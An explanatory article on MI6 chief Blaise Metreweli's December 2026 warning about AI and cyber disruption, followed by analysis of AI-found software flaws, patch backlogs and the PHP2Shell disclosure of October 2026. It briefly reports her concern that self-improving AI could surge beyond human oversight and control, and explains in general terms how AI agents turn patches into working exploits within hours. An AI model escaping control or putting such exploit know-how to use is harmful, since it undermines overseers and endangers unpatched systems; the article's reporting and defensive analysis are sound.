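# The MI6 chief's December 2026 warning about AI, conflict and cyber disruption

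## What Metreweli said in Doha

On Saturday 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, warned that artificial intelligence (AI) was speeding up conflict and that the world should expect "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption ahead". She spoke at the Doha Forum, a yearly policy conference in Qatar convened by the country's Amir, according to Gulf Times' *HH the Amir inaugurates 24th Doha Forum* (2026). The British government published the text online that day under the title *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*. These were only her second public remarks since she became chief, according to the Reuters report *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) in The Straits Times.

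MI6, officially the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), gathers secret intelligence outside Britain, largely from human sources. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is responsible for defending British computers, rather than MI6. It publishes security advice and helps organisations respond to serious attacks. A third body, the AI Security Institute, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to hack a network or make a weapon. Metreweli said that the institute receives 0.004% of global AI spending, or one pound in every 25,000 (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). So when the chief of MI6 talks about software flaws or dangerous models, she is partly describing these other bodies' work. Her own service can add knowledge of what foreign governments and armed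 groups want to do with such flaws and models.

Metreweli is a career intelligence officer who joined MI6 in 1999, and the first woman to lead it. She previously ran its technology and innovation, the post known as "Q", as Constantin notes. She took over from Richard Moore as chief on 1 October 2025. AFP's report in Al-Monitor, *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026), gives the date as June 2025, which is when the government announced her appointment.

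Her warning depends on a few terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's records by changing a number in a web address. An exploit is a working method or program for taking advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. The software's maker has to write the patch, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it, so a flaw can stay open on thousands of machines long after the maker has dealt with it. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. It can examine a program by reading the code, guessing where a flaw might be, running a test and trying again.

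### Conflict, tech and trust

Metreweli organised the speech around three connected forces, "conflict, tech and trust". She said more than 65 conflicts had involved states in the previous year. She gave no source for the figure, but it is close to the standard academic count by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which recorded 61 for 2024. She argued that the overlaps between conflicts make each one harder to settle. Troops from North Korea and Africa are in Russia, and Iran-backed groups have extended the fighting across Lebanon and Yemen.

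In her account, technology is raising "the pace and scale of every threat" and wearing people down. They have to respond to autonomous systems that run nonstop, and they may react by withdrawing. Nations may do the same, walling off their own technology even as they grow more dependent on one another's. The loss of trust follows from the other two forces, since conflict makes people suspicious and technology "makes deception cheap".

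On this basis, Metreweli forecast that 2027 would bring "a world of unpeace that is complex, contested and on an escalatory path". Lucas Kello, a scholar of international relations, had used "unpeace" in *The Virtual Weapon and International Order* (2017) for cyber conflict that is too harmful to count as peace but not violent enough to count as war. Metreweli used the word more broadly, to cover drones, sabotage, assassination plots, hacking and "cognitive warfare", meaning hostile attempts to change what a population believes or to divide it. She also said that a ceasefire neither side believes in is not peace.

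Metreweli argued that unpeace is dangerous by contrasting it with declared war, in which everyone knows that there is a war, armed forces follow doctrine, and negotiation can end it. Sub-threshold attacks, which the attacker keeps below the level that would start open war, have no doctrine or settled norms. A government that suffers one has trouble knowing when and how to act, and the chances of misunderstanding, miscalculation and escalation grow. She added that "increasingly available and autonomous tools, trained in this time of tension" may bring "unprecedented danger". She did not explain the remark about training. She may have meant that AI models learn from material that people wrote in a hostile period, or that armies are now preparing such systems for use against particular rivals.

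### Russia, Iran and China

Metreweli put Russian casualties in Ukraine at more than 1.6 million, including over 600,000 dead, with 50,000 more killed or wounded every month. But Russia had taken 0.3% of Ukraine during 2026, or roughly 1,800 square kilometres. She expected the "grinding attrition" to continue, and said that Russia, frustrated at the front, had turned to attacking civilians and deterring the countries that support Ukraine. According to the Straits Times, she described Russian sabotage, assassination attempts, espionage and cyberattacks across Europe. Russia has repeatedly denied such accusations.

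In her remarks on Russia, Metreweli told her audience to expect more cognitive warfare "as Russia dramatically increases its misinformation budget and AI scale personalised manipulation", according to The Straits Times. Personalised manipulation sends each person a message that plays on what the sender knows about them, instead of sending everyone the same one, and a language model can write those messages very cheaply. Her example was a "completely fake" story from that week about a call between the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, and the French President, Emmanuel Macron. It is a weak example, because a single false story that anyone can read is an old technique, and in the words Reuters quoted she did not say that AI had produced it.

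She also tried to ease tensions with Russia. She said the West was not on an "inexorable path to major conflict" with Moscow and that Britain had no plan to inflict "strategic defeat" on it.

Her message to Iran had the same two parts. The United States and Israel had attacked the country earlier in 2026, and Metreweli said that only a diplomatic settlement could end the conflict. She then accused the Iranian government of holding the Strait of Hormuz "hostage", rearming and harassing its neighbours, which she said could restart the war. She also quoted the Persian poet Rumi, saying "There is a field. I'll meet you there", according to Euronews' *UK spy chief describes a new era of "unpeace"* (2026). Esmaeil Baqaei, the spokesman of Iran's foreign ministry, responded the same day that a party which had sided with Iran's attackers "lacks the moral standing to lecture others", according to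 *Tehran* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. The Iranian embassy in London also replied with a verse by Rumi, in which the world is a mountain and our actions are a shout that comes back as an echo.

Metreweli wanted to talk to China about AI itself. She said that China remained a security challenge for Britain, but that an AI system a company releases in one country soon reaches users in others, so no government can manage the danger alone. Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026) reports that she recalled the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where Britain and China both backed a declaration on AI safety, and that she proposed crisis hotlines and incident reporting. She announced no agreement or timetable.

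### The claims about AI

Metreweli said MI6 had adopted AI early and studied how states and rogue actors were using and abusing the technology. She said the agency was "with the labs" and took part in debates about safety, which gave it an "unusual and privileged view of both the promise and the peril". The quotations come from the Associated Press (AP) report in Newsday's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). She then made several claims, which the news agencies did not all report in the same words or order.

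Metreweli said that AI's effect on cyber security had become visible in recent weeks "as defenders race to patch vulnerabilities discovered by AI". Constantin, who worked from the official text, prints the forecast of "broad, complex cyber disruption" directly after that sentence. Al-Monitor puts the forecast after a sentence about chemical and biological weapons, and Newsday opens with the "potentially catastrophic risks" and the cyber disruption side by side. In Constantin's version, she expected the disruption to follow from the discovery of so many software flaws. Because of the different order, a reader of the agency reports could easily think she was predicting something larger, involving weapons.

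Metreweli then listed dangers that MI6 and its partners were "tracking". The first was that AI might speed up "access to or the development of chemical, biological or autonomous weapons", as Al-Monitor quotes her. The Straits Times has "access to the development of" them. With the extra "or", the warning covers acquiring a weapon as well as making one. She also listed attacks on critical national infrastructure, meaning essential systems such as power, water, transport, health and finance, and attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent a message. Reuters quotes her as saying that cryptography "underpins our society", while AP's paraphrase has "the global economy". The Straits Times posted its Reuters story almost two hours before the government posted the official text, so the reporter may have transcribed the speech as she spoke.

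A more important difference is that Newsday ties the whole list to "rogue actors", while the sentence Reuters quotes doesn't include any actor. AI would probably add much more to what a small group can do than to what a large state can do, because the state already employs chemists, weapons engineers and codebreakers. How new the danger is therefore depends partly on whether Metreweli meant states or small groups, which is unclear from her quoted words.

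Her last claim was about AI advancing faster than people can supervise it. She spoke of "unprecedented leaps" in capability and "imminent recursive self-improvement", which means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. If that happens, the speed of progress no longer depends on how fast human researchers work, and the people who test and supervise each system may not finish before the next one arrives. She therefore called for mechanisms to stop AI from surging "beyond our ability to oversee or control" it. In California the same day, CIA director John Ratcliffe was asked about her remarks and preferred to talk about disease research and food and water security. According to Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?*, he said AI was "like any technology" and needed directing to the right ends.

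Much of this had developed since her first public speech as chief, in London on 15 December 2025, which was mainly about Russia. In that speech she named AI, along with biotechnology and quantum computing, as one of several technologies that were changing conflict, and told her officers to become as comfortable with computer code as with human sources. She also warned that highly personalised tools could become a means of conflict and control, so her worry about manipulation is at least a year old. In Doha Metreweli repeated her view that the world was in a space between peace and war and that conflict was not inevitable, but added that the threats had "sharpened". She also now described the race to patch flaws found by AI as already happening.

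### Observed, tracked and predicted

Some of Metreweli's claims describe events she said had already occurred, some name dangers MI6 is watching for, and some are forecasts. The table groups them this way and includes the support she offered in the official text and in the agencies' quotations.

| Claim | Kind | Support she offered |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders are racing to patch flaws that AI discovered | Observed | "In recent weeks"; no flaw, product or victim |
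| AI is accelerating conflict and driving mistrust | Observed | The fake story about Burnham and Macron, for mistrust; no case of AI making a conflict faster |
| AI might help attacks on critical national infrastructure | Tracked | None |
| AI might help attacks on cryptography | Tracked | None |
| AI might speed up access to chemical, biological or autonomous weapons | Tracked | None |
| Broad, complex cyber disruption is coming | Predicted | The race to patch; no date or scale |
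| Personalised manipulation will grow | Predicted | A rising Russian misinformation budget, without a figure |
| AI will soon improve itself, and could outrun human control | Predicted | "Unprecedented leaps" in capability |

Metreweli gave figures on Ukraine for casualties, monthly losses and a percentage of territory, which an outsider can compare with other estimates, but she gave nothing on the dangers of AI that anyone could check in the same way. Newsday mentions two events from the same week that might have served as evidence. The US National Security Agency and the AI industry had warned about the future of digital defences, and Burnham had disclosed an "AI-enabled" attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system. But AP supplied both as background and did not quote her citing either as evidence.

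Metreweli also did not say how likely any of it was. British intelligence analysts normally use terms with defined probabilities. On the government's published scale, "likely" means 55 to 75 per cent. She came close to this style when she called attrition the "most likely scenario" in Ukraine. On AI she used "might", "should expect" and "imminent", none of which is on the scale. She used "imminent", the strongest of the three, for her claim about self-improving AI. That is perhaps the claim on which a secret service has the least special knowledge, because the evidence is mostly held by the companies that build AI.

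Some of the silence has an obvious reason. The chief of MI6 cannot reveal what an agent inside a foreign government has reported without endangering the agent, and by convention she cannot release an ally's intelligence without the ally's consent. A description of an unpatched vulnerability would help attackers, so it has to stay secret until a patch is ready, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Details of how a model helped with a biological weapon would also be dangerous to reveal. AI companies may show the government unreleased models on condition that it keeps them confidential.

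Listeners therefore cannot tell how strong the secret evidence behind a claim is. In 2002, for example, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that drew on MI6 reporting. Lord Butler's official review found two years later that the dossier had put more weight on the intelligence than it could support. Metreweli was also speaking in support of a policy, since the government plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of leading economies, to seek a global agreement on AI. This doesn't make her wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from outside MI6.

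Public evidence exists for several of the claims. After releasing a patch, a software maker usually describes the flaw and often credits whoever found it, including AI systems. Organisations report some of the attacks they suffer, cryptographers publish their results, and the AI Security Institute and the companies release some of their tests. There is much less public evidence for the claims about Russian budgets and what hostile states intend to do with AI, so outsiders depend far more on Metreweli's word for those.

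## How AI finds software flaws faster than they are repaired

Metreweli offered one piece of evidence for her forecast of cyber disruption, the race to patch flaws that AI had found "before they are exposed and exploited", as Al-Monitor quotes her. Outsiders can check much of this evidence, and several events in the weeks before her speech fit her description. On 13 November the year's count of publicly disclosed software flaws passed 100,000. A serious flaw in the programming language Java became public a few days later. Around the same time, Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and other large organisations had outages that some press reports linked to hurried patching.

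The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had already told organisations in May to prepare for a surge of urgent software updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. He thought skilled people using AI were becoming more likely to find and exploit flaws on a large scale.

### From discovery to installation

Anthropic (2026), the American company that makes the Claude models, publishes a dashboard of flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. One entry is a critical flaw in Ghost, a program for running websites and newsletters. A visitor who had not logged in could send Ghost text that its database would run as a command, and so read any record in the database. Before users are safe from a flaw like this, someone has to find it, confirm it and report it privately to the maintainers. The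 maintainers then have to write a patch, and the people who run the software have to test and install the patch.

AI has sped up finding flaws more than repairing them. A human specialist might spend weeks reading a large program to find one useful flaw. An AI agent can trace a user's input through the code, guess where the program fails to make it safe, and test the guess on its own copy of the software. The result is clear because the test request either retrieves a private record or doesn't. Thousands of copies of the agent can search different files at once, and a wrong guess wastes only computing time.

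Yan Shoshitaishvili, a professor at Arizona State University, described an experiment at the Black Hat security conference in August. His team's benchmark was a press report that Claude Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, had found 479 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. OpenAI's earlier GPT models found about 300. When the team gave three GPT models a workflow like the one Mythos uses, the total rose to around 600, and training on the properties of known flaws raised it to roughly 1,000, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026). The comparison with Mythos isn't a fair one, because the team set its own count against a figure from the press. But the result suggests that restricting access to Mythos doesn't prevent attackers from gaining the same ability, since they can build workflows too.

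The team then found flaws faster than it could report them, because a proper report needs detailed research and a proposed fix. Maintainers also struggle to keep up with the reports they receive. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool with many billion installations. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that the first wave of AI reports was mostly nonsense. One described a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened. He stopped paying rewards for reports on 1 February 2026. Good reports then began to arrive in large numbers, and these take more work because he can't dismiss them at a glance. In his experience, AI is now very good at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug matters for security, so a person has to spend hours to days on each report deciding that.

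Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw waits before publishing the details so that users have time to update. Anthropic says the convention is to wait 90 days after discovering the flaw, or about 45 days after the patch if the patch comes sooner. Until then, Anthropic publishes only a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but people can use it later to check that the published details match.

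The wait is safe only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, and AI makes it more likely that someone will. Stenberg now gets duplicate reports because several people run the same tools on the same code, and attackers can run those tools too.

Stenberg says that a flaw is usually quick to fix once he has confirmed it, although the reports rarely include a fix. An AI model can draft one, but a maintainer who accepts it without reading it risks adding a new flaw. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

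Installing a patch can take longer than any other step. Other companies build curl into their products, so each of them has to adopt the new version before its customers can install it. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws does not show that users have widely installed the patches. Large companies can hire extra workers for this, but a small hospital or a town council can't. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found.

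### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, according to VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks vulnerabilities. Under Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model to find and repair flaws in important software. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that the project began with twelve large technology partners and later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries. The project turned up more than 10,000 candidate flaws of high or critical severity in its first month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*. By then, reviewers had confirmed 1,726 findings as real, and maintainers had patched 97.

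Anthropic has since updated its dashboard, but Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Comparing the two sets of figures shows how the open-source part of the work has gone. The last row of the table is calculated by subtraction.

| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
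|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Some of the unpatched reports don't need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check, so they may include false alarms, and maintainers sometimes decide that a real bug isn't worth fixing.

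Maintainers haven't seen a second, larger backlog. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic sends the most serious-looking findings to review first, so a smaller share of the rest may be real. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws had reached maintainers, though somebody had already reported some of the remaining 4,000-plus. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". When the list stood at 23,019 candidates, VulnCheck estimated that clearing it would take about 2.4 years at the pace at that time, and it expected other people to find many of the same flaws in the meantime.

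Not everyone trusts these numbers. The security writer Bruce Schneier thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). After following the published records for five months, VulnCheck concluded that "they just don’t reconcile", though it agreed that AI tools are extremely useful for finding flaws. The dispute is hard to settle because coordinated disclosure requires Anthropic to withhold the details that would prove its findings.

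### How a backlog grows

A small invented example shows why a gap between finding and fixing is so hard to close. Suppose a company learns of 100 flaws a week in its software and can repair 60. The backlog after some number of weeks is

starting backlog + (arrivals per week − repairs per week) × weeks

so it grows by 40 a week. After a year it is 2,080, and a flaw that joins the end of the queue waits about 35 weeks for its turn. Now suppose the company doubles its repair capacity to 120 a week. The backlog shrinks, but only by 20 a week, because the other 100 repairs go to new arrivals.

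| Backlog after | Capacity stays at 60 | Capacity doubles in week 10 | Capacity doubles in week 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 30 weeks | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 52 weeks | 2,080 | 0 | 2,080 |
| 104 weeks | 4,160 | 0 | 1,040 |
| 156 weeks | 6,240 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the repair team in week 10 clears the backlog in 20 weeks, but if the team is doubled only after a year, clearing it takes two more years at the same weekly cost. If better AI doubles the number of flaws found to 200 a week, the backlog would still grow by 80 a week even with the doubled team.

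The open-source maintainers in Anthropic's figures are much worse off than the invented company. They receive 21 reports a day and make three patches, so even if they doubled their patches, the backlog would still grow by about 15 a day. They would have to work roughly seven times as fast to stop it growing.

### The count passes 100,000

Disclosed flaws are usually measured by the number of records in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each known flaw its own number. Hendrix and Faler report that the 2026 count passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Counting services differ a little, and *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites one that stood at 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for all of 2025. In September, the count passed the 66,000 that an industry forecast had predicted for the whole of 2026, according to DefectDojo's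 *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026).

The pace also rose during the year. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, had 57,883 records at the end of August, or about 240 a day, compared with around 130 a day in 2025. If its count is comparable with the one Cornelißen cites, the average rose to about 530 a day over the next ten or eleven weeks.

Microsoft's monthly releases, which contain most of its fixes, followed the same course. WeLiveSecurity counts 169 flaws in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July, a record at the time. Only 208 of June's flaws were in Microsoft's own products, so the larger numbers partly reflect flaws in other people's code. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post for Talos, the security group of the network company Cisco, counts 975 in September and 1,415 in October, compared with an average of about 100 a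 month before June.

Glasswing directly accounts for very little of this. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVE records up to 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Many other researchers and companies were searching code with AI by then, and some causes were unrelated to AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions organisations clearing backlogs of records and people looking at open-source projects that nobody had examined closely. Zero Day Clock adds that more organisations may now issue CVE numbers, so the count would have grown somewhat even if no one had found more flaws.

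A count of flaws is little guide to any one of them, as the Java flaw shows. Hendrix and Faler treat it as another big discovery in the AI wave and quote The New York Times, which says that government agencies and about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use the language. They don't describe the flaw itself, so its severity is hard to judge from their account. Its reach is easier to understand, because a flaw in a language or a common component can affect everything built with it, and many owners don't know that the component is there. The critical flaws in PHP, another web language, had caused a similar scramble in October.

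### Why more disclosures need not mean more danger

Software flaws exist before anyone finds them. When a defender finds one first and users install the patch, those users are safer, even though the count of published flaws (CVEs) rises by one. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, uses AI to find and resolve hundreds of issues in a single release cycle, according to APNIC. These fixes are good for Firefox users, though they make a chart of disclosures look alarming.

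Attackers also ignore most flaws. Michael Roytman of the firm Empirical Security counted about 48,000 flaws disclosed in 2025, of which about 700, or roughly 1.5%, showed evidence of exploitation. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) puts the rate for flaws discovered by AI at about 1% in July 2026. These rates can rise, since attacks may occur or be detected months after a flaw is disclosed.

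How much exploitation has grown is disputed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws it knows attackers have used. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that disclosures rose 105% in a year while additions to this list rose 37%. Attackers had exploited three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release and one of the 1,415 in October's. *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), a later count by the IT firm KBY Technologies, reports 324 additions to CISA's list by 27 November, against 224 in 2025, a rise of 45%.

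Google's researchers found that exploitation grew much faster, by almost 100%, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. If that is right, attacks have nearly kept up with disclosures. The estimates may differ partly because they use different lists. Zero Day Clock combines CISA's list with several others and had 674 exploited flaws by the end of August, about twice what CISA alone had by late November. By all these counts, attackers are using more flaws than before, with increases of between about a third and 100%, so the danger has grown, but probably by less than the headline figure of 100,000 implies.

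If attackers will use only two of the invented company's 100 weekly flaws, and the company can tell which two, it can fix those immediately and leave the rest in the backlog. Common severity scores don't identify them, because a score rates how much harm a flaw could do, not whether anybody is using it. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends considering evidence of exploitation, whether the affected machine is exposed, and what the business would lose. But evidence of exploitation arrives only after somebody has been attacked, and attackers can now act within hours of a disclosure.

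### When the patch causes the outage

Patching a working program can break something. The new version may reject input that another system relied on the old one to accept. Some patches need a restart, and machines may come back in the wrong order or with an old setting. Careful operators therefore test a patch on a copy of the system and then on a few real machines before installing it everywhere, and they keep a way to restore the old version. This can take days or weeks. When hundreds of patches arrive together, a team has to cut testing short or leave flaws open for longer. WeLiveSecurity's Tony Anscombe warned in August that the flood of patches could lead to either.

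A bad update can do enormous damage. In July 2024 a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights in many countries. It changed the rules the software used to detect attacks, so it wasn't strictly a patch, but it reached customers in the same way, automatically and all at once. CrowdStrike and Microsoft both confirmed the cause.

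The evidence about November 2026 is far weaker. Hendrix and Faler list outages at Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the FAA and the US National Security Agency within about a week, and read them as a hint that hurried patching is causing failures. They link to The Wall Street Journal for that inference, but cite no statement of cause from any of the five organisations. The cluster is suspicious in a period of heavy patching, but large organisations also have outages because of failed hardware, expired certificates and ordinary mistakes, and a reporter who expects patching to break things will notice the cases that fit.

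To establish the cause, an operator would have to identify the change made just before the failure and show that reversing it restored the service. The public evidence makes patching a plausible cause of some of these outages but doesn't establish it as the cause of any. Metreweli didn't say whether she had such failures in mind when she spoke of "disruption", but the word could cover them, since a hasty patch can stop a bank's customers from paying their bills just as an attack can.

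### Whether the flaws will run out

Some security researchers think the surge will end by itself. In *There's only so much code*, Dontje argues that people wrote more software over the past 30 years than they could ever examine. AI can examine all of it, and new discoveries should fall once it has been through the old code. Meanwhile, developers can run the same tools on new code before they release it. Anscombe imagines software with almost no flaws, although he allows that this may be "misplaced optimism". AI may also speed up repairs. DefectDojo sells an agent that proposes fixes, and customers can approve each one or let the agent run on its own.

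Some early signs support this. Hendrix and Faler cite a 9 November report that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw indications that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked. Torvalds sees only one project, though a very large one. A few days later, Jason Clinton, a security chief at Anthropic, was reported to expect the opposite, a "vulnerability tsunami" within months that would leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure. VulnCheck considers it unclear whether the high volumes will continue.

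The Arizona State experiment weakens the optimists' case. When the team searched the same kernel with better methods, the total rose from 300 to 1,000, so even when searches stop finding flaws, there may be others that current tools can't detect. Each stronger model could start another wave. I expect later waves to be smaller in well-maintained software, because a program has a limited number of serious mistakes and developers will catch more of them before release, though nobody has shown this for a program as large as Linux.

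Even if discovery does slow down, fixing a flaw doesn't protect a machine that nobody updates. Rob Joyce, a former White House cyber adviser, made this objection in September 2025, before Mythos existed. He expected people to welcome AI that finds and patches bugs before attackers exploit them, but he said "we suck at patching", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Google and other big technology companies may fix their flaws quickly, he said, but much other technology is not so well maintained. The maker of an old router may have gone out of business. A factory may be unable to stop the controller that runs its production line, and a hospital scanner may depend on an operating system that no longer receives patches.

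For these machines, the progress that the optimists describe makes things worse, because every disclosure reveals another way in to attackers and no patch follows. Flaws can persist even when a patch exists. The maintainers of Log4j, a widely used Java component, released a patch for its flaw within days in December 2021, but the US Cyber Safety Review Board predicted the following year that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

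Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security business, argues that code will eventually be harder to exploit than ever, but that the transition creates "a critical window of risk" (deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*). Experts at the August security conferences in Las Vegas expected a "rocky" few years, according to Miller (2026), in *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*. Metreweli likewise forecast "a period" of disruption rather than a permanent condition.

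Some machines will never get a patch, so the remaining defence is to keep attackers from reaching them. Paul Chichester of the NCSC said in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, "We all have systems we can’t patch." He advised organisations to reduce what they expose, deal with their old systems and control access more tightly. For example, a hospital can take its old scanner off the internet and let only one well-protected computer connect to it. The scanner still has the flaw, but an attacker has to break into that computer first.

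## How a known flaw becomes an attack within hours

A software maker can't send a patch to its customers without also giving it to attackers. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. If the new version rejects a kind of input that the old one accepted, the old one probably handled that input badly. The maker's advisory, the public notice that comes with a patch, narrows the search by naming the affected versions and the harm an attacker could do. Leaving those details out would hurt users, who need them to judge how urgent the update is.

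To turn a clue into an attack, somebody has to work out how to reach the faulty code from outside and then make it fail reliably in a way that helps the attacker. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, cites a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND in which professionals took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. An AI agent can now do much of this work in hours. It can compare the two versions, install a vulnerable copy, try an attack on it and correct its own mistakes. This is easier than finding a new flaw, because the agent starts with evidence that a flaw exists and roughly where it is.

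The exposure window opens when attackers have a working exploit and closes when a machine's owner installs the patch, so each machine has its own window. Suppose a company always installs patches 30 days after release. If attackers need 22 days to build an exploit, the company is exposed for eight days. If they need four hours, it is exposed for almost all 30 days. The window can also open before a patch exists, if attackers find the flaw themselves or hear about it.

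AI didn't start this trend. Ezra and Zhang cite figures from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, showing that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to the first attack using it fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023. By 2025 it was minus seven days, so the first attack came on average a week before disclosure. These averages cover only the flaws that attackers did use, and they fell below zero before AI agents were much use for hacking. State groups and ransomware gangs were already that fast. In December 2025, groups linked to China began attacking React2Shell, a flaw in a popular tool for building websites, within hours of its disclosure, according to CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief. Ezra and Zhang argue that AI has mainly allowed other attackers to work at this speed.

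### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October, its maintainers patched two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let a stranger run commands on a website's server without logging in. One of them had been in the code for 14 years, according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

PHP's developers had known about the bug since 2024, when an outside security audit found it. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports their explanation for the delay in fixing it. Nobody knew how to take over a server with the bug, and every possible fix had a drawback. One might break existing websites, another might make servers easier to crash, and another would have required changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The few developers who understood that part of PHP had other work,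 so the fix stalled and restarted for months.

On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported that the bug was far more serious. It had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a programme, described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, that helps open-source projects find and repair flaws. The AI-assisted researchers took two weeks to turn the old bug into working exploits, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. The security company Wiz found both flaws independently, and so did audits by OpenAI and the firm Trail of Bits. Other projects have reason to worry that their old bugs could also be exploited, since many have a list of bugs once judged harmless because nobody knew how to exploit them.

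For the next two months OpenAI led a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security companies. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes, while firms such as Wiz and the network company Cloudflare helped prepare protections for unpatched sites. The largest hosting companies were to receive the patches early, and everyone else would get them at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. The group wanted secrecy until then because current models can quickly write an exploit for a new flaw, according to Krazit (2026) in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*.

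The secrecy held for about nine weeks, then broke down over five days. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-made software packages, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, wrote in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints that the company found the same flaw that night with a frontier model and a basic prompt. The coalition gave Chainguard the full details the next day.

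That Saturday, 17 October, one of Amazon's decoy servers recorded somebody trying to exploit the flaws. Moses traced the attempt only as far as a commercial anonymisation network, so the sender is unknown. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. The dates fit this claim, since Calif's report came more than two months before the first recorded attempt, but a careful attacker could have used the flaws earlier without touching a decoy.

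Rumours reached social media on 19 October. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit behind the language, brought its disclosure forward by a day, but it couldn't release the patches at once because it was still packaging them. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against several targets. It deleted the video, but copies circulated, and the foundation says they sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit. Early on 21 October, more than six hours before the agreed time, Chainguard released software containing the fix. The foundation complained that any attacker could now study the fix "while every other PHP user was still waiting for the release". Lorenc apologised for the added stress but defended the maintainers' work and publicly explained the choice.

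By then attacks had begun to spread. Decoys run by the security company OffSeq received their first suspicious request at 21:57 UTC on 20 October, about 16 hours before the patches came out, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). The decoys can only record requests, so they don't show whether this one would have worked on a real server. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that large-scale attempts started shortly after the patches came out.

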